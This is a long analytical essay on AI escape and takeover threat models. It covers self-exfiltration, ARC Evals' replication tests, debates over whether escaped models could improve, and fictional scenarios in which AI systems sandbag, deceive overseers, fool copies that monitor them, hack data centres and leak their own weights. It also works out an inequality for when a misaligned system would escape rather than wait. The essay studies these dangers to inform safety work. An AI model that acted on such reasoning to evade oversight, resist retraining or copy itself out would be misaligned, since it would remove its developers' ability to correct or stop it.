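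The escape begins as a way around a traffic limit. Magma's monitoring stops the model from sending too many web requests from its own address, so it looks for another place to send them from. It finds twelve American data centres with enough suitable chips, breaks into one in Montana, deletes the jobs running there and starts a copy of itself.

Magma's staff begin to investigate about twenty hours after the first hack, and the data centre cuts the parent model's power a couple of hours after they ask it to. They then take eight hours to persuade officials to shut down the Montana site. Engineers take another ten hours to realise that more copies are running in China, Iran and Europe. American officials struggle to get other governments to act. In China and Iran, the copies have made deals with the authorities, who let them use a large share of the available computing power to destabilise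 the United States.

The improvement comes after all this. A week after the accident the system is substantially smarter, and it has optimised its own code so that each copy needs much less hardware. A week later it can design robots good enough to replace people. The scenario gives little detail on how the system becomes smarter, as opposed to more efficient. But it does address the shortage of chips outside the developer's data centres, by suggesting that a rival government might supply them.

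The author concluded that while AI systems remain at about human level, copying the weights to other data centres is a crucial step in nearly any takeover, so protecting the weights from the model itself could be extremely promising, if anyone can find a way to do it. A reader doubted an earlier part of the plot, questioning whether a company could simulate an economy well enough to train such a model, or would then leave it unwatched. Someone replied that machine-learning engineers do sometimes leave a run alone for a day.

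The lesson fits this plot well, because Magma discovers the trouble within a day and wants to stop it. It is less convincing as a rule about nearly all takeovers. In Cotra's story, the developer makes the copies itself and doesn't want to switch them off while they are producing discoveries. The rule as stated doesn't cover her Alex, which eventually far exceeds human ability, but a human-level system could also be too profitable or too well trusted for anyone to shut down.

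### Measuring the ability to escape

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023) that the key question about models that might not share their developers' goals is whether they can take their own weights. He counted a model as under control if its owner could take it down, restrict access to it, move it or delete it. His rule of thumb for the near future was that you control the model if it runs on your servers. If it runs on someone else's, the administrators may not answer or cooperate, and copies are so easy to make that you are unlikely to find them all.

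A model could escape by persuading or tricking an employee into taking the weights, or by exploiting a flaw in the software or machines that run it. How hard this is depends on the company, so Leike wanted developers to test whether a model could persuade their own engineers and find bugs in the software that protects their own servers.

Leike thought that skill in machine-learning research mattered little for escape, because the model only has to install and debug some inference software, which it could steal or download. Research skill matters afterwards, because it affects how much harm an escaped model can do. A model could therefore be good at escaping and bad at improving itself, or the reverse, and a single test would not measure both abilities.

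Leike did not expect an escaped model to improve much. To compete with the leading companies, it would need many chips and world-class research ability. If a model had that ability, its original owner could also use it to build better models, provided they could keep it aligned. Leike expected the escaped copy to fall behind and perhaps pay its cloud bills through a niche business or crime, which could still cause a lot of harm.

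Leike also noted that better defences make escape harder, but that any model that does get through them will be more capable and so more dangerous. As with Bostrom's box, a system would have to become more capable before it could escape, but the added capability could come from the developer's next training run rather than from self-directed improvement.

### ARC Evals tests life after an escape

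ARC Evals, the organisation that became METR, proposed autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) as a threat in July 2023, and Kinniment and colleagues tested AI agents for the abilities it requires. They built four agents from two versions of GPT-4 and one of Claude, Anthropic's model. At each step, the model wrote its reasoning and chose an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The scaffolding carried out the action and added the result to the next prompt.

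A person watched each run and intercepted actions that might affect outsiders. When an agent refused a task, the person edited the refusal into an agreement and let the agent continue, because the team was testing ability rather than willingness.

The twelve tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to stealing a Harvard student's login details with a phishing email (the student had consented, and the team intercepted the emails). Others included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, installing an open model on a rented server and writing a new agent. The team chose tasks it thought were easier than ARA, so that a system capable of ARA would very probably pass most of them.

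The best agent completed four of the twelve tasks. It found the password, made a phone call, listed the BBC's most-read articles and looked up an election figure on Wikipedia. No agent completed any of the other eight. In the phishing task, one agent took more than a hundred actions but researched a different person with the target's name, built an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page, and got stuck in a loop while signing up for web hosting. Another agent, asked to make sure its own scaffolding would restart after a failure, ran a command that would have shut the agent down if the scaffolding on that machine had been real.

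Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from capable of ARA. They warned that their tests could not rule out that the next generation of models would be capable of it, partly because better scaffolding or some fine-tuning might make a large difference. The warning was sensible, since later models did much better on replication tests.

### Two abilities under one name

The ARA tests skip the hard part of Leike's problem, which is stealing the weights. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left that step out because they wanted the threshold to apply to models that someone had leaked or stolen. Leike likewise thought that ARA skills mattered only once a model was out.

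But their definition of ARA also covers two different achievements that can follow an escape, and it puts them in a single item. Besides gathering resources and getting around obstacles, a system has to install its weights and scaffolding on new machines "and make improvements to itself".

The team included improvement because it wanted to know when it would become very difficult to put a limit on what a system might do. Thousands or millions of copies, running for years, might fine-tune themselves, write better scaffolding and possibly train more advanced successors. This is roughly the escape-first order, in which self-improvement is part of the danger of replication.

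An ARC Evals researcher tried to define the threshold more exactly in some rough notes. In the notes' scenario, someone sets up a system in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, its own weights and a little money. The system meets the threshold if it can earn more than it spends, set up a few copies that can do the same, and become plausibly hard to shut down. It must also cope with the changes a year might bring, such as a new security check at a few banks, but it need not cope with every bank requiring customers to appear in person.

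The notes sorted sample tasks by difficulty and placed self-improvement tasks at more than one level. Almost any system capable of ARA should be able to fix a small bug in its own browsing tool. Fine-tuning a small open model was borderline, since a system might fail at it and still be capable of ARA. Planning and running fine-tuning to improve an agent across a whole range of ARA tasks, including collecting the data, was probably harder than anything ARA required. A system could therefore be capable of ARA with only a modest ability to improve itself.

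Anthropic used a version that leaves out improvement. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), a later replication test, quotes Anthropic's criteria as gathering resources, exploiting software flaws, deceiving people and surviving without human help. A system that ran a small fraud business for years without becoming more capable could clearly meet these criteria.

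Such a system would escape without improving, whereas Clippy has to survive outside and also train a better successor there. Alex shows the opposite problem with a combined test. A model that excelled at machine-learning research but could not earn money or rent a server would fall short of ARA, yet inside Magma it would not need to do either.

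## The dispute over whether an escaped system could keep up, or would want to

Leike expected an escaped model to fall behind the company it had left. In May 2024 a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argued that an escaped model could become unstoppable anyway. The escape-first order requires that the system can improve itself after escaping, using whatever computers it can find, and that improving serves its goals. The discussion under the post contains most of the arguments that people still use about these two requirements.

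### Improvement through persistence

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, warned that the world was approaching a point of no return. In his scenario, someone might leak a model that can earn money, copy itself and avoid detection, or release it as open weights (a file anyone can download), so the model would not need to steal its own weights. If a chip costs a dollar an hour to rent, a system that reliably earns more than that from each chip can rent more chips with the surplus, and the number of copies grows exponentially for a while. Segerie expected the growth to level off, but thought that by then it would probably be too late to get rid of the system. Copies of the original file would be on file-sharing networks, others could lie dormant on home computers, and the system could spread again from any one place where it survived.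 Switching off the internet to stop it would also stop the deliveries that feed cities.

In this scenario, escaped systems improve through selection. Copies that earn more or hide better last longer, which favours capability and self-preserving behaviour, such as playing dead during a search. Segerie put a 60% probability on an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control once a system can adapt fully. A fully adaptive system could, among other things, resist shutdown and fine-tune itself slightly so that its file no longer matches the digital fingerprint investigators are looking for. He thought the first such systems might be quite stupid and worried more about the next generation.

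Selection requires variation, though, and exact copies of a file have none. Someone or something has to create variants through fine-tuning or new scaffolding, and absorb the losses from those that fail. People in the discussion agreed that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design. This makes open-source developers a more important source of improvement, since they keep finding ways to shrink models and run them on scattered hardware. Segerie thought they were only a little behind the leading companies on compute, and not far behind on techniques.

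A system that escapes first and then improves by using what people publish hardly directs its own improvement. The escape-first order usually implies that the system does more of that work itself.

### The disadvantages of being outside

The leading reply under the post argued that autonomous replication by systems of human or slightly superhuman ability was not a serious threat. Such a system would operate at the fringes of society while people tried to find it and shut it down. To stay relevant, it would also have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories' systems, with far less compute. If it grew large enough to spend millions of dollars, it would resemble a large criminal organisation, which the police have many ways of detecting.

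The reply conceded that a superintelligence could manage all this. But a superintelligence would most likely be developed in a laboratory with a great many chips, so the improvement would come before the escape. In the meantime, companies would be deploying millions of copies of possibly misaligned models on sensitive work, including AI research. The reply treated these copies as the greater concern, which favours the scenario of improvement without escape. It also pointed out that researchers had introduced ARA mainly as a benchmark, an ability that is easy to measure and roughly tracks other dangers, but that people had come to treat it as a prediction.

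Another reader doubted that an escaped system could support itself. Companies can legally run the same kind of agent, and can let it rent its own servers and learn from its results while staff keep the power to shut it down. Competition between these companies would push the price of AI services towards the cost of the chips, so an escaped system selling the same services would have no profit to spend on growth. Crime might be more profitable, but it would give victims and banks a reason to look for the system.

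Others thought that even a human-level system would be hard to eliminate. High-end chips are scattered around the world, and sellers often ask few questions. One reader had just rented three machines, each with eight such chips, without an identity check. A system could also pay people to buy chips in shops or set up fake start-ups, then divide itself into dozens or hundreds of cells with separate security, as insurgent groups do. The participant who made this argument did not claim that rogue systems could obtain 5% of the world's chips or that surviving would let them take over.

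A rough calculation in the thread supports the view that survival is feasible. It was for a very large model, with 10 terabytes of weights, split across 20 rented machines with eight chips each. With ordinary data-centre connections, the machines could produce perhaps 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, enough for 300 agents if each needs about 50. At Segerie's price of a dollar per chip per hour, the 160 chips would cost $160 an hour, so each agent would have to earn about 53 cents an hour. Even at several times that price, covering the cost looks possible for a system that can find work.

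People also might not try to hunt the system down. One participant knew of no law against autonomous AI systems that otherwise obey the law. If some of them ran small businesses and did no visible harm, governments might never agree to remove them. This participant was only about 60% confident that humanity would respond with a serious effort.

These replies make a good case that an escaped system could survive, but a much weaker one that it could keep up with a laboratory. Most of them therefore support a scenario in which the system escapes but does not improve.

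### An illustrative calculation

Whether an escaped system could keep up depends largely on how much research slows down when chips are scarce. A simple example, with numbers assumed for illustration, shows how sensitive the answer is to that slowdown.

Suppose a laboratory triples the efficiency of its software every year, so that it needs a third as much compute for the same result. A system escapes with the laboratory's current software and has a fraction *f* of its compute. After *t* years, the efficiency of each side's software has multiplied by

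laboratory: 3^*t*

outsider: 3^(*f*^*a* × *t*)

The exponent *a* describes how much the pace of improvement depends on chips. If *a* is 0, the outsider improves as fast as the laboratory, however many chips it has. If *a* is 1, an outsider with a hundredth of the laboratory's chips improves at a hundredth of its pace. The figures in the table assume that *f* is 1/100 and that the laboratory stops all software research one year after the escape.

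| *a* | Outsider's improvement per year | Laboratory's lead after one year | Further time to close the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.55× | 1.9× | 1.5 years |
| 0.5 | 1.12× | 2.7× | 9 years |
| 1 | 1.01× | 3.0× | 99 years |

When *a* is 0.5, for example, *f*^*a* is 0.1, so the outsider makes a tenth of a year's normal progress in the first year and needs nine more years to make the rest. If the laboratory never stops, the outsider never catches up. After three years, the laboratory's software would be about 19 times as efficient as the outsider's if *a* is 0.5, and about 7 times if *a* is 0.2.

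An escaped system may not be able to get even a hundredth of a laboratory's compute. If the laboratory had a million chips, the system would need 10,000 to reach that share, which would cost about $88 million a year at a dollar per chip per hour. An operation of that size would be much easier to find than one using 160 chips.

The example also leaves out the compute gap itself. Once the outsider has caught up in software, it still has a hundredth of the laboratory's hardware. To make up for that with software alone, its software would need to become a hundred times as efficient as the laboratory's. The total wait after the laboratory stops would then be about 51 years if *a* is 0.5, or 12 years if *a* is 0.2, and longer if the laboratory keeps buying chips.

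A reader in the 2024 discussion asked why an escaped system with good hacking skills wouldn't keep up by stealing the laboratories' progress. If it stole the latest algorithms, the software gap would disappear at once, whatever the value of *a*. But it would have to train a new model to benefit from many of them, unless it stole new weights as well. The laboratory would also have had time to improve its security with the help of better models. A system that relied on theft would therefore have to keep breaching the security of a laboratory that was improving faster than it was.

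The example omits feedback as well. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which could speed up both sides.

### How much a shortage of chips slows research

Nobody has measured *a* for an escaped system, but economists have tried to estimate how much compute limits research inside AI companies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used a model in which

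*rate of algorithmic improvement* = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*

Here *A* is the quality of the current algorithms, and *φ* describes whether improvements get easier or harder to find as *A* rises. *F* is research effort, which combines compute for experiments with thinking by people or AI systems. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, allows for the waste when many researchers work in parallel, and *θ* is a constant.

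Whitfill and Wu asked whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If so, a company that automated its researchers could make rapid progress with the chips it already has. Otherwise, its many AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips to test their ideas.

Whitfill and Wu's data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations. They looked at how the companies' mix of chips and staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when two inputs can easily replace each other and zero when they cannot do so at all. Using raw compute, they got 2.58, which suggests that thinking can replace a great deal of compute. But companies may have to test ideas on models close to the size of their best ones, and those have grown enormously. When Whitfill and Wu instead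 counted how many such experiments a company could afford, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two results support opposite conclusions, and the data cannot show which is right. For example, Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They ask readers to treat the results with caution.

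Their model has a useful implication for an escaped system, although they don't discuss one. A company's staff do some of its thinking, but an escaped system would need chips for both thinking and experiments. With a hundredth of the chips, it could do a hundredth as much of both. In this model, *F* would then also fall to a hundredth, however well one input can replace the other. Compared with a laboratory that has fully automated its research, the outsider's pace would fall by a factor of 100^*λ*, so *a* in the illustration is the same as *λ*. A value of 0.2 would mean that a hundred times as much research effort produces only about two and a half times as much progress. That would help the outsider, but it would require parallel research to be extremely wasteful.

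If progress depends on near-frontier experiments, an escaped system could also try to improve only models a hundredth the size of the laboratory's large ones. It could then run about as many relevant experiments as the laboratory does. But it might make good progress on small models without learning how to improve a model as large as itself.

A laboratory also has human staff, which matters if AI systems cannot yet do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves shortages of training and experimental compute out of its model and focuses on when AI thinking can replace human thinking. In the model, research consists of many interdependent tasks, some of which only people can do. Better technology gets more research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that need a person. The model describes an AI developer, which can assign its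 staff to whatever the AI can't do. An escaped system has no staff, so more chips would not be enough as long as it couldn't do some necessary tasks itself. It would have to hire people or persuade them to help, and any of them might report it.

### Feedback on a small cluster

Feedback could eventually matter more than the starting number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that for acceleration to sustain itself, a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the gain per point since the launch of coding agents, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, was about 9%. The effect has been growing, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

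The threshold concerns how much more productive research becomes for each point on the index, so it does not depend directly on the size of the cluster. If research productivity responds the same way on a small cluster, an escaped system would cross the threshold at the same level of technology as a laboratory, but the resulting acceleration would be slower. With research at a tenth of the pace, an acceleration that took a laboratory one year would take the escaped system ten. Feedback would therefore help an escaped system improve, but not catch up unless the laboratories stopped.

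Below the threshold, laboratories have kept progress from slowing by adding chips and people, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute. An escaped system that cannot expand would therefore do worse than the table suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising AI code, from broad ones that matter in the wider economy. An escaped system might become much better at narrow tasks without improving as much at earning money or hiding from investigators.

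Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, tried something like the outsider's task on a very small scale. As an ordinary user, he gave an AI system a single general prompt asking it to train the largest language model it could in its current environment. It did, and it improved the model when he asked. Conitzer was surprised by how easy this was, but the new model was poor, which he attributed to its size. He suggested that a few key algorithmic improvements might be enough for an AI system to train a model more powerful than itself. An outsider might find them too, though a laboratory can run many more attempts.

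The time between a closed model's release and that of an open-weight model of similar ability gives a rough idea of how quickly groups with fewer resources catch up. An escaped system working alone would probably be slower, since the companies behind the best open-weight models have data centres, researchers and legal incomes. It could download those models, and if it could run them, it would never have to be further behind than the best one available. But it would then be handing its work to a different model, which might have different goals.

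### If the laboratories pause

The argument that an escaped system couldn't keep up is strongest while laboratories are making rapid progress. If they slow down or stop because AI has become too dangerous, an escaped system has more time to catch up. One participant in the 2024 discussion gave this as the main reason to worry about rogue systems, and guessed that fairly powerful ones could make a serious attempt to slow AI development 20% less likely to work.

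According to the leading reply, a world able to pause AI development could also easily throttle rogue systems. It compared them to North Korea's weapons programme during an imagined arms race between the United States and China over a much more destructive weapon. North Korea would be a real but smaller problem, which the great powers could deal with if they had the will to stop their own race.

This answer is partly right, because some of the same measures would serve both purposes. Governments that track large collections of chips to enforce a pause could also notice when an unknown customer assembles one. But a pause mainly has to bind a few companies with known offices, employees and data centres, while throttling rogue systems means dealing with thousands of chip owners, including some in countries that took no part in the agreement. If the leading companies paused voluntarily, there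 might be no system for finding chips elsewhere.

But throttling can help without being complete. In the illustration above, suppose governments cut the outsider's share of compute from 1/100 to 1/10,000. If *a* is 0.5, the time to close a one-year software lead rises from 9 years to 99. If *a* is 0.2, it rises from 1.5 years to about 5.3. A policy that never finds the last copy could still protect a short pause if chips matter a lot for research and the system cannot steal what it needs. A long pause would be harder to protect. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* ranks a severe internal rogue deployment above self-exfiltration, mainly because an escaped copy would probably have much less compute. It gives self-exfiltration more weight if a pause of over five years seems likely.

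An escaped system could also make a pause harder to agree on. Conitzer analyses two developers who each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. A developer gains 1 by starting, and each process does expected damage *r* to both developers. If the damage adds up and *r* is 3/4, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither started. If *r* is 3/2, starting is a mistake even for a selfish developer.

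The result changes if a second process adds no danger, perhaps because such processes either always end in disaster or never do. With *r* at 3/2, each developer gets 0 if both hold back and −1/2 if both start. Both outcomes are stable, because a developer who starts alone gets −1/2, while one who holds back alone suffers the damage without the benefit and gets −3/2. Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and share a house that might be extremely flammable. If one tenant is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too.

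Conitzer does not consider an escaped system, but it would be like a third tenant who has already lit a candle and refuses to put it out. If the damage is not cumulative, each developer gets −1/2 by starting and −3/2 by holding back, so an agreement to pause collapses. If the damage is cumulative, a developer still loses more than it gains by starting, and the pause can hold. A small, slow escaped system seems closer to the second case, because a developer's own process would bring dangers that the escaped system does not yet pose. The risk is that developers exaggerate the escaped system's progress to justify their own.

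### A successor with different goals

The argument so far assumes that an escaped system would improve itself if it could. The usual reason is that a more capable system is better at achieving almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this overlooks the risk that a more capable successor might have different goals. The original system would then be in the same position as people who build an AI they cannot control. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, treats words such as "fear" and "want" as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act.

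His example is a system that makes paper clips. It could build a stronger system and give it the same objective, the score that training teaches a model to raise. But if each system gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, the stronger system would compete with the original for the same steel.

The original could instead tie both systems to one shared score. Salib thinks this would fail too, because a trained system does not necessarily pursue the score it was trained on. In one experiment he cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. Training always included more chests than keys, so the AI learned to collect every key. When researchers later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. Similarly, the original paper-clip system might have learned to value bending metal, while its successor discovers that casting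 is more efficient and comes to value that. The successor would then improve on the shared score but fail by the original's own values. The original can't easily copy its real goals into the successor, because they are spread over billions of weights that nobody knows how to read.

A system that changes its own weights still faces this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical work, treats building a successor that shares an agent's goals and keeping the agent's own goals stable over time as much the same problem. Salib adds that a system that had drifted would not want to go back, because it would now be protecting its new goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) found, in a theoretical model, that an agent that chooses its modifications imperfectly can drift from its original goals exponentially, while an agent that only lacks information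 does not have this problem.

According to Salib, whether a system holds back from improving itself depends on whether it first becomes able to improve itself, to recognise the risk of doing so, or to align a successor with its own goals.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the system does | Danger to people, in Salib's first assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Improving, recognising the risk, aligning | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
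| Improving, aligning, recognising the risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| Recognising the risk, improving, aligning | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognising the risk, aligning, improving | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Aligning first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib considers the third row the most likely. To recognise the risk, a system has to understand its own situation, which it would probably need to do for advanced AI research anyway. Aligning a more capable mind seems harder than recognising the risk or doing the research, since human researchers can already improve AI but cannot reliably align it. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

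His argument counts against both escape-first and improve-first, because both require the system to improve itself. Taken alone, it favours escape without improvement, because a system could escape with its present goals and postpone changing its weights until it knew how to do so safely.

But Salib's objection applies most clearly to new training. Better prompts, tools and scaffolding don't change the weights, so they should threaten the system's goals less, and an escaped system would have the resources for them. Salib also considers faster hardware relatively low-risk, though he expects the system would have to act in the physical world to get it, perhaps even by building a chip factory, and people might notice.

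Even copying, which looks like the safest method because exact copies have the same goals, can create rivals. Salib points out that a goal can refer to the system that has it. If a system values the metal that *it* bends, each copy values the metal that it bends itself and competes with the others. Large groups also tend to behave in ways that none of their members intended. Both are problems for Segerie's scenario, which needs many copies to spread over a long period without getting in each other's way.

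### Whether seeing the risk is enough to stop

Human developers are the obvious test of Salib's reasoning, because many of them say that more capable AI systems might kill everyone and still go on building them. Salib attributes this partly to an arms race, and cites work in game theory suggesting that AI systems could overcome such problems more easily than people can. That may be true of systems that can communicate and verify one another's promises, but rival companies would have strong reasons to prevent such coordination, and could retrain or discard a model that refused to help with research.

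Salib first posted the paper in May 2023. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build their successors, which is weak evidence against a plateau. But these systems may not yet have the kind of stable goals Salib has in mind. If they don't, we can learn little from their cooperation about how systems with such goals would behave.

In his paper, Conitzer asks whether people should let an AI start improving itself, and takes no position on whether it would choose to. He concludes that nobody can claim the process is safe while the risks are so poorly understood. At an AI safety event in October 2026, his working group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed. The suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to ensuring that AI would not fill the universe with space probes. Conitzer thought they varied so widely because the group's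 members were imagining different outcomes.

Conitzer sees a problem like Salib's for people who automate alignment research. Some developers hope that AI systems will work out how to align later ones. Conitzer replies that if people automate this research completely, the system that takes over the work will be the last one they align themselves, and any mistake they make in it would pass to every later system. If he is right that people cannot yet align AI systems reliably, then an AI of roughly human ability probably can't either, which supports Salib's claim that alignment comes last.

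### The cost of waiting

Salib's system can keep its goals by declining to change, but a system inside a company may not have that option. The developer can retrain it at any time and will probably replace it with a new model before long. Retraining or replacement could produce the successor with different goals that the system was trying to avoid.

A system in that position has to choose between risks. It could leave early and preserve a copy of its current weights, which favours escape-first, or escape without improvement if it then avoids further training. It could also stay and use its research work to influence the next model, which favours improvement without escape. To choose the second course, it only has to expect that a successor it has influenced will be closer to its goals than one the developer trains without interference, even if it hasn't completely solved alignment. This condition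 is much weaker than the one in Salib's table, and a system might meet it while still regarding self-improvement as dangerous.

The system also risks discovery whether it tries to escape or stays. An escape attempt concentrates the risk in a short period, and if it fails, the developer could delete the system or tighten security. Staying spreads the risk over a longer period, but each new test gives the developer another chance to notice something wrong.

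A simple inequality compares these risks. Let *s* be the probability that an escape would succeed today, and *s*′ the probability that it would succeed a year from now. Let *q* be the probability that the developer discovers, retrains or replaces the system in the meantime. If the system cares only about getting out with its goals intact, it should wait when

(1 − *q*) × *s*′ > *s*

Suppose *s* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.5. Waiting then makes sense only if *s*′, the chance of success in a year, is above 0.4. In the older improve-first stories, the system becomes so much more capable than its guards that success is almost certain. If *s*′ is 1, the system should wait unless *q* is above 0.8. Frequent retraining and good detection raise *q*, which encourages a weaker system to try early. Strong security that also holds against more capable systems lowers both *s* and *s*′, which gives the system less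 reason to try at all.

The inequality leaves out the value of what the system can do by staying. Inside a laboratory, it may have a large share of the chips and help train the next model. If it escapes, it may have 160 rented chips and a reason to hide. A system that expects to keep its access could therefore prefer to stay even if it were certain it could escape.

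## Four scenarios published in 2025 and the order each assumes

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent takeover scenario, describes a system that could probably escape but chooses to stay. In three other scenarios from 2025, copies of the system escape, though at very different levels of ability. All four have dates or at least a definite sequence of events, so the writers had to decide where the system's chips were at each stage and what its developers could see. This makes it easier to find the assumption that puts escape before improvement, or improvement before escape.

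### *AI 2027*: improvement without escape

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains its models to be especially good at AI research, so that each one speeds up work on the next. The story expresses this speedup as a multiplier on algorithmic progress. At 3×, OpenBrain makes the progress in one month that would have taken three without AI help.

| Date in the story | System | Multiplier | Its part in the research |
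|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5× | Solves well-specified coding problems under close management |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3× | Designs and carries out experiments almost as well as the top human experts |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4× | Codes better than any person, with 200,000 copies running |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain's best system | 25× | Does most of the research, while few employees can still contribute |
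| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50× | Beats every human researcher, with 300,000 copies thinking about 50 times as fast as people |

The multiplier grows more slowly than the AI workforce because experiments still need chips. It also covers only algorithmic progress, which Kokotajlo and colleagues think accounts for about half of AI progress, with larger computers supplying the rest. So they count Agent-3's 4× as roughly a doubling overall. The multiplier rises steeply after March because automated coders build exercises in the skills Agent-3 still lacks, such as judging which experiments are worth running.

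In January 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive if it escaped, by hacking into AI servers, installing copies of itself and avoiding detection, though nobody knows how well it would do over the following weeks. Agent-2 never uses this ability in the scenario. A month later the Chinese government steals its weights, and the copies then work for DeepCent, China's leading AI company.

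OpenBrain later closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres. A thief would now need more than three months to copy out Agent-3, a file of about 10 terabytes, which implies a speed of less than about 10 megabits a second. A model that tried to send out its own weights by the same route would face the same delay.

Agent-4 has a motive to escape because its training gave it goals that differ from OpenBrain's. The training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and OpenBrain could check honesty in only a few areas. Agent-4 therefore cares about succeeding and about AI progress, and treats the company's rules as a nuisance. But if it appears obedient, OpenBrain will keep giving it more responsibility, including the design of Agent-5. Kokotajlo and colleagues think an escape is possible but not the most likely course, since someone would eventually notice and Agent-4 would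 lose more than it gained.

Agent-4 wants Agent-5, its more capable successor, to serve its goals. OpenBrain orders and pays for the research, and most of it can happen openly because aligning Agent-5 to Agent-4 is technically very similar to aligning it to OpenBrain's rules. Agent-4 disguises the rest. Its own goals are a mix of drives that it hasn't sorted out, so it simplifies the task by giving Agent-5 a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. It then works out how its own network functions and rewrites much of it as something closer to ordinary code. The result, in November 2027, is Agent-5, which is more intelligent than Agent-4 and cheaper to run.

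### A vote of six to four

OpenBrain's staff have a chance to prevent this in September, when they find evidence against Agent-4. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if they had been doing badly on purpose. Tools that read the network's activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover during unrelated work. By then Agent-4 handles much of the company's cybersecurity, and copies of the much less intelligent Agent-3 check its work.

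The public learns about the problem in October, when someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company managers and government officials then decides whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. The members know that DeepCent is only two months behind, and the evidence is inconclusive.

In one ending, they vote 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 finishes Agent-5. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to officials and gradually gains control of the economy and the armed forces. By mid-2028 it has nearly complete control of OpenBrain's computers, with permission, so no copy has to escape from a data centre. In 2030 an AI designed by Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart kills almost everyone. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible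 chance of keeping control. Even then, Agent-5 avoids an open coup because people could probably still switch it off.

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. It then questions isolated older versions about their research, and they contradict one another. The contradictions convince the company's leaders to shut Agent-4 down and replace it with a model that reasons in readable English. The new model speeds up research 20×, compared with 70× for Agent-4 by that time. If the same ten people vote in both endings, only two need to change their votes to switch the outcome.

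The close vote weakens the case for staying. If the committee was equally likely to vote either way, then by the inequality in the previous section, Agent-4 should stay only if an immediate escape would be less than half as likely to succeed as a later one with Agent-5's help. Agent-5 might be powerful enough to meet that condition, but it isn't obvious.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also give reasons why a system like Agent-4 might leave after all. Aligning a successor could be too difficult. The system might lose little by getting caught if the company was in too much of a hurry to fix the copies that stayed behind. Escaped copies could also act quickly, without waiting for human approval.

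### Clymer's U3: control inside, copies outside

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, published in February 2025 by the AI safety researcher Clymer, tells a faster and more violent story. Clymer called it his worst nightmare and said he did not expect progress to be so fast or so hard to control.

In the story, a company named OpenEye trains a system called U3. By October 2025 U3 writes almost all the company's code, and soon it also chooses most of its own experiments. Staff look at about 1% of these at most. OpenEye has let its models reason in strings of numbers instead of words, so nobody can follow U3's reasoning. Its goals drift from those OpenEye intended, and it hides the change because training would correct anything it revealed.

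U3's first priority is to become more intelligent, which OpenEye also wants. It begins at about the level of a top researcher working at ten times human speed. It then creates many small versions of itself that search in parallel for its weaknesses, and large, fast versions that write training data to correct those weaknesses. Within weeks U3 does difficult research tasks at 100 times the speed of human experts. Its speed later levels off at about 1,000 times theirs, as software improvements become hard to find.

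U3 turns against OpenEye in March 2026. Until then, the company has controlled U3 partly by having copies of it watch one another. OpenEye stages fake rebellions to check that the copies report them, but U3 can now convince them that a particular rebellion is real. U3 plants malware throughout OpenEye's code and takes control of the machines in the company's data centres. From then on, U3 controls the results of experiments, so it can make a good method of reading its thoughts look worthless and a bad one look like a breakthrough. U3 estimates that people would need nearly six months to clean up the damage.

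At this stage U3 is an internal rogue deployment. OpenEye could presumably still cut the power, but it doesn't know it has a reason to.

U3 escapes by helping people who already want to steal it. It stops closing OpenEye's security holes and gives a compressed copy of itself to an informant for Israeli intelligence. Within months it is running in data centres in Israel, China and Russia. One copy reaches the internet through a cloud server that Russian operatives set up hastily. The free copies take remote jobs, trade on financial markets and run scams, and spend the money on chips. Eventually they have the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used data-centre chips.

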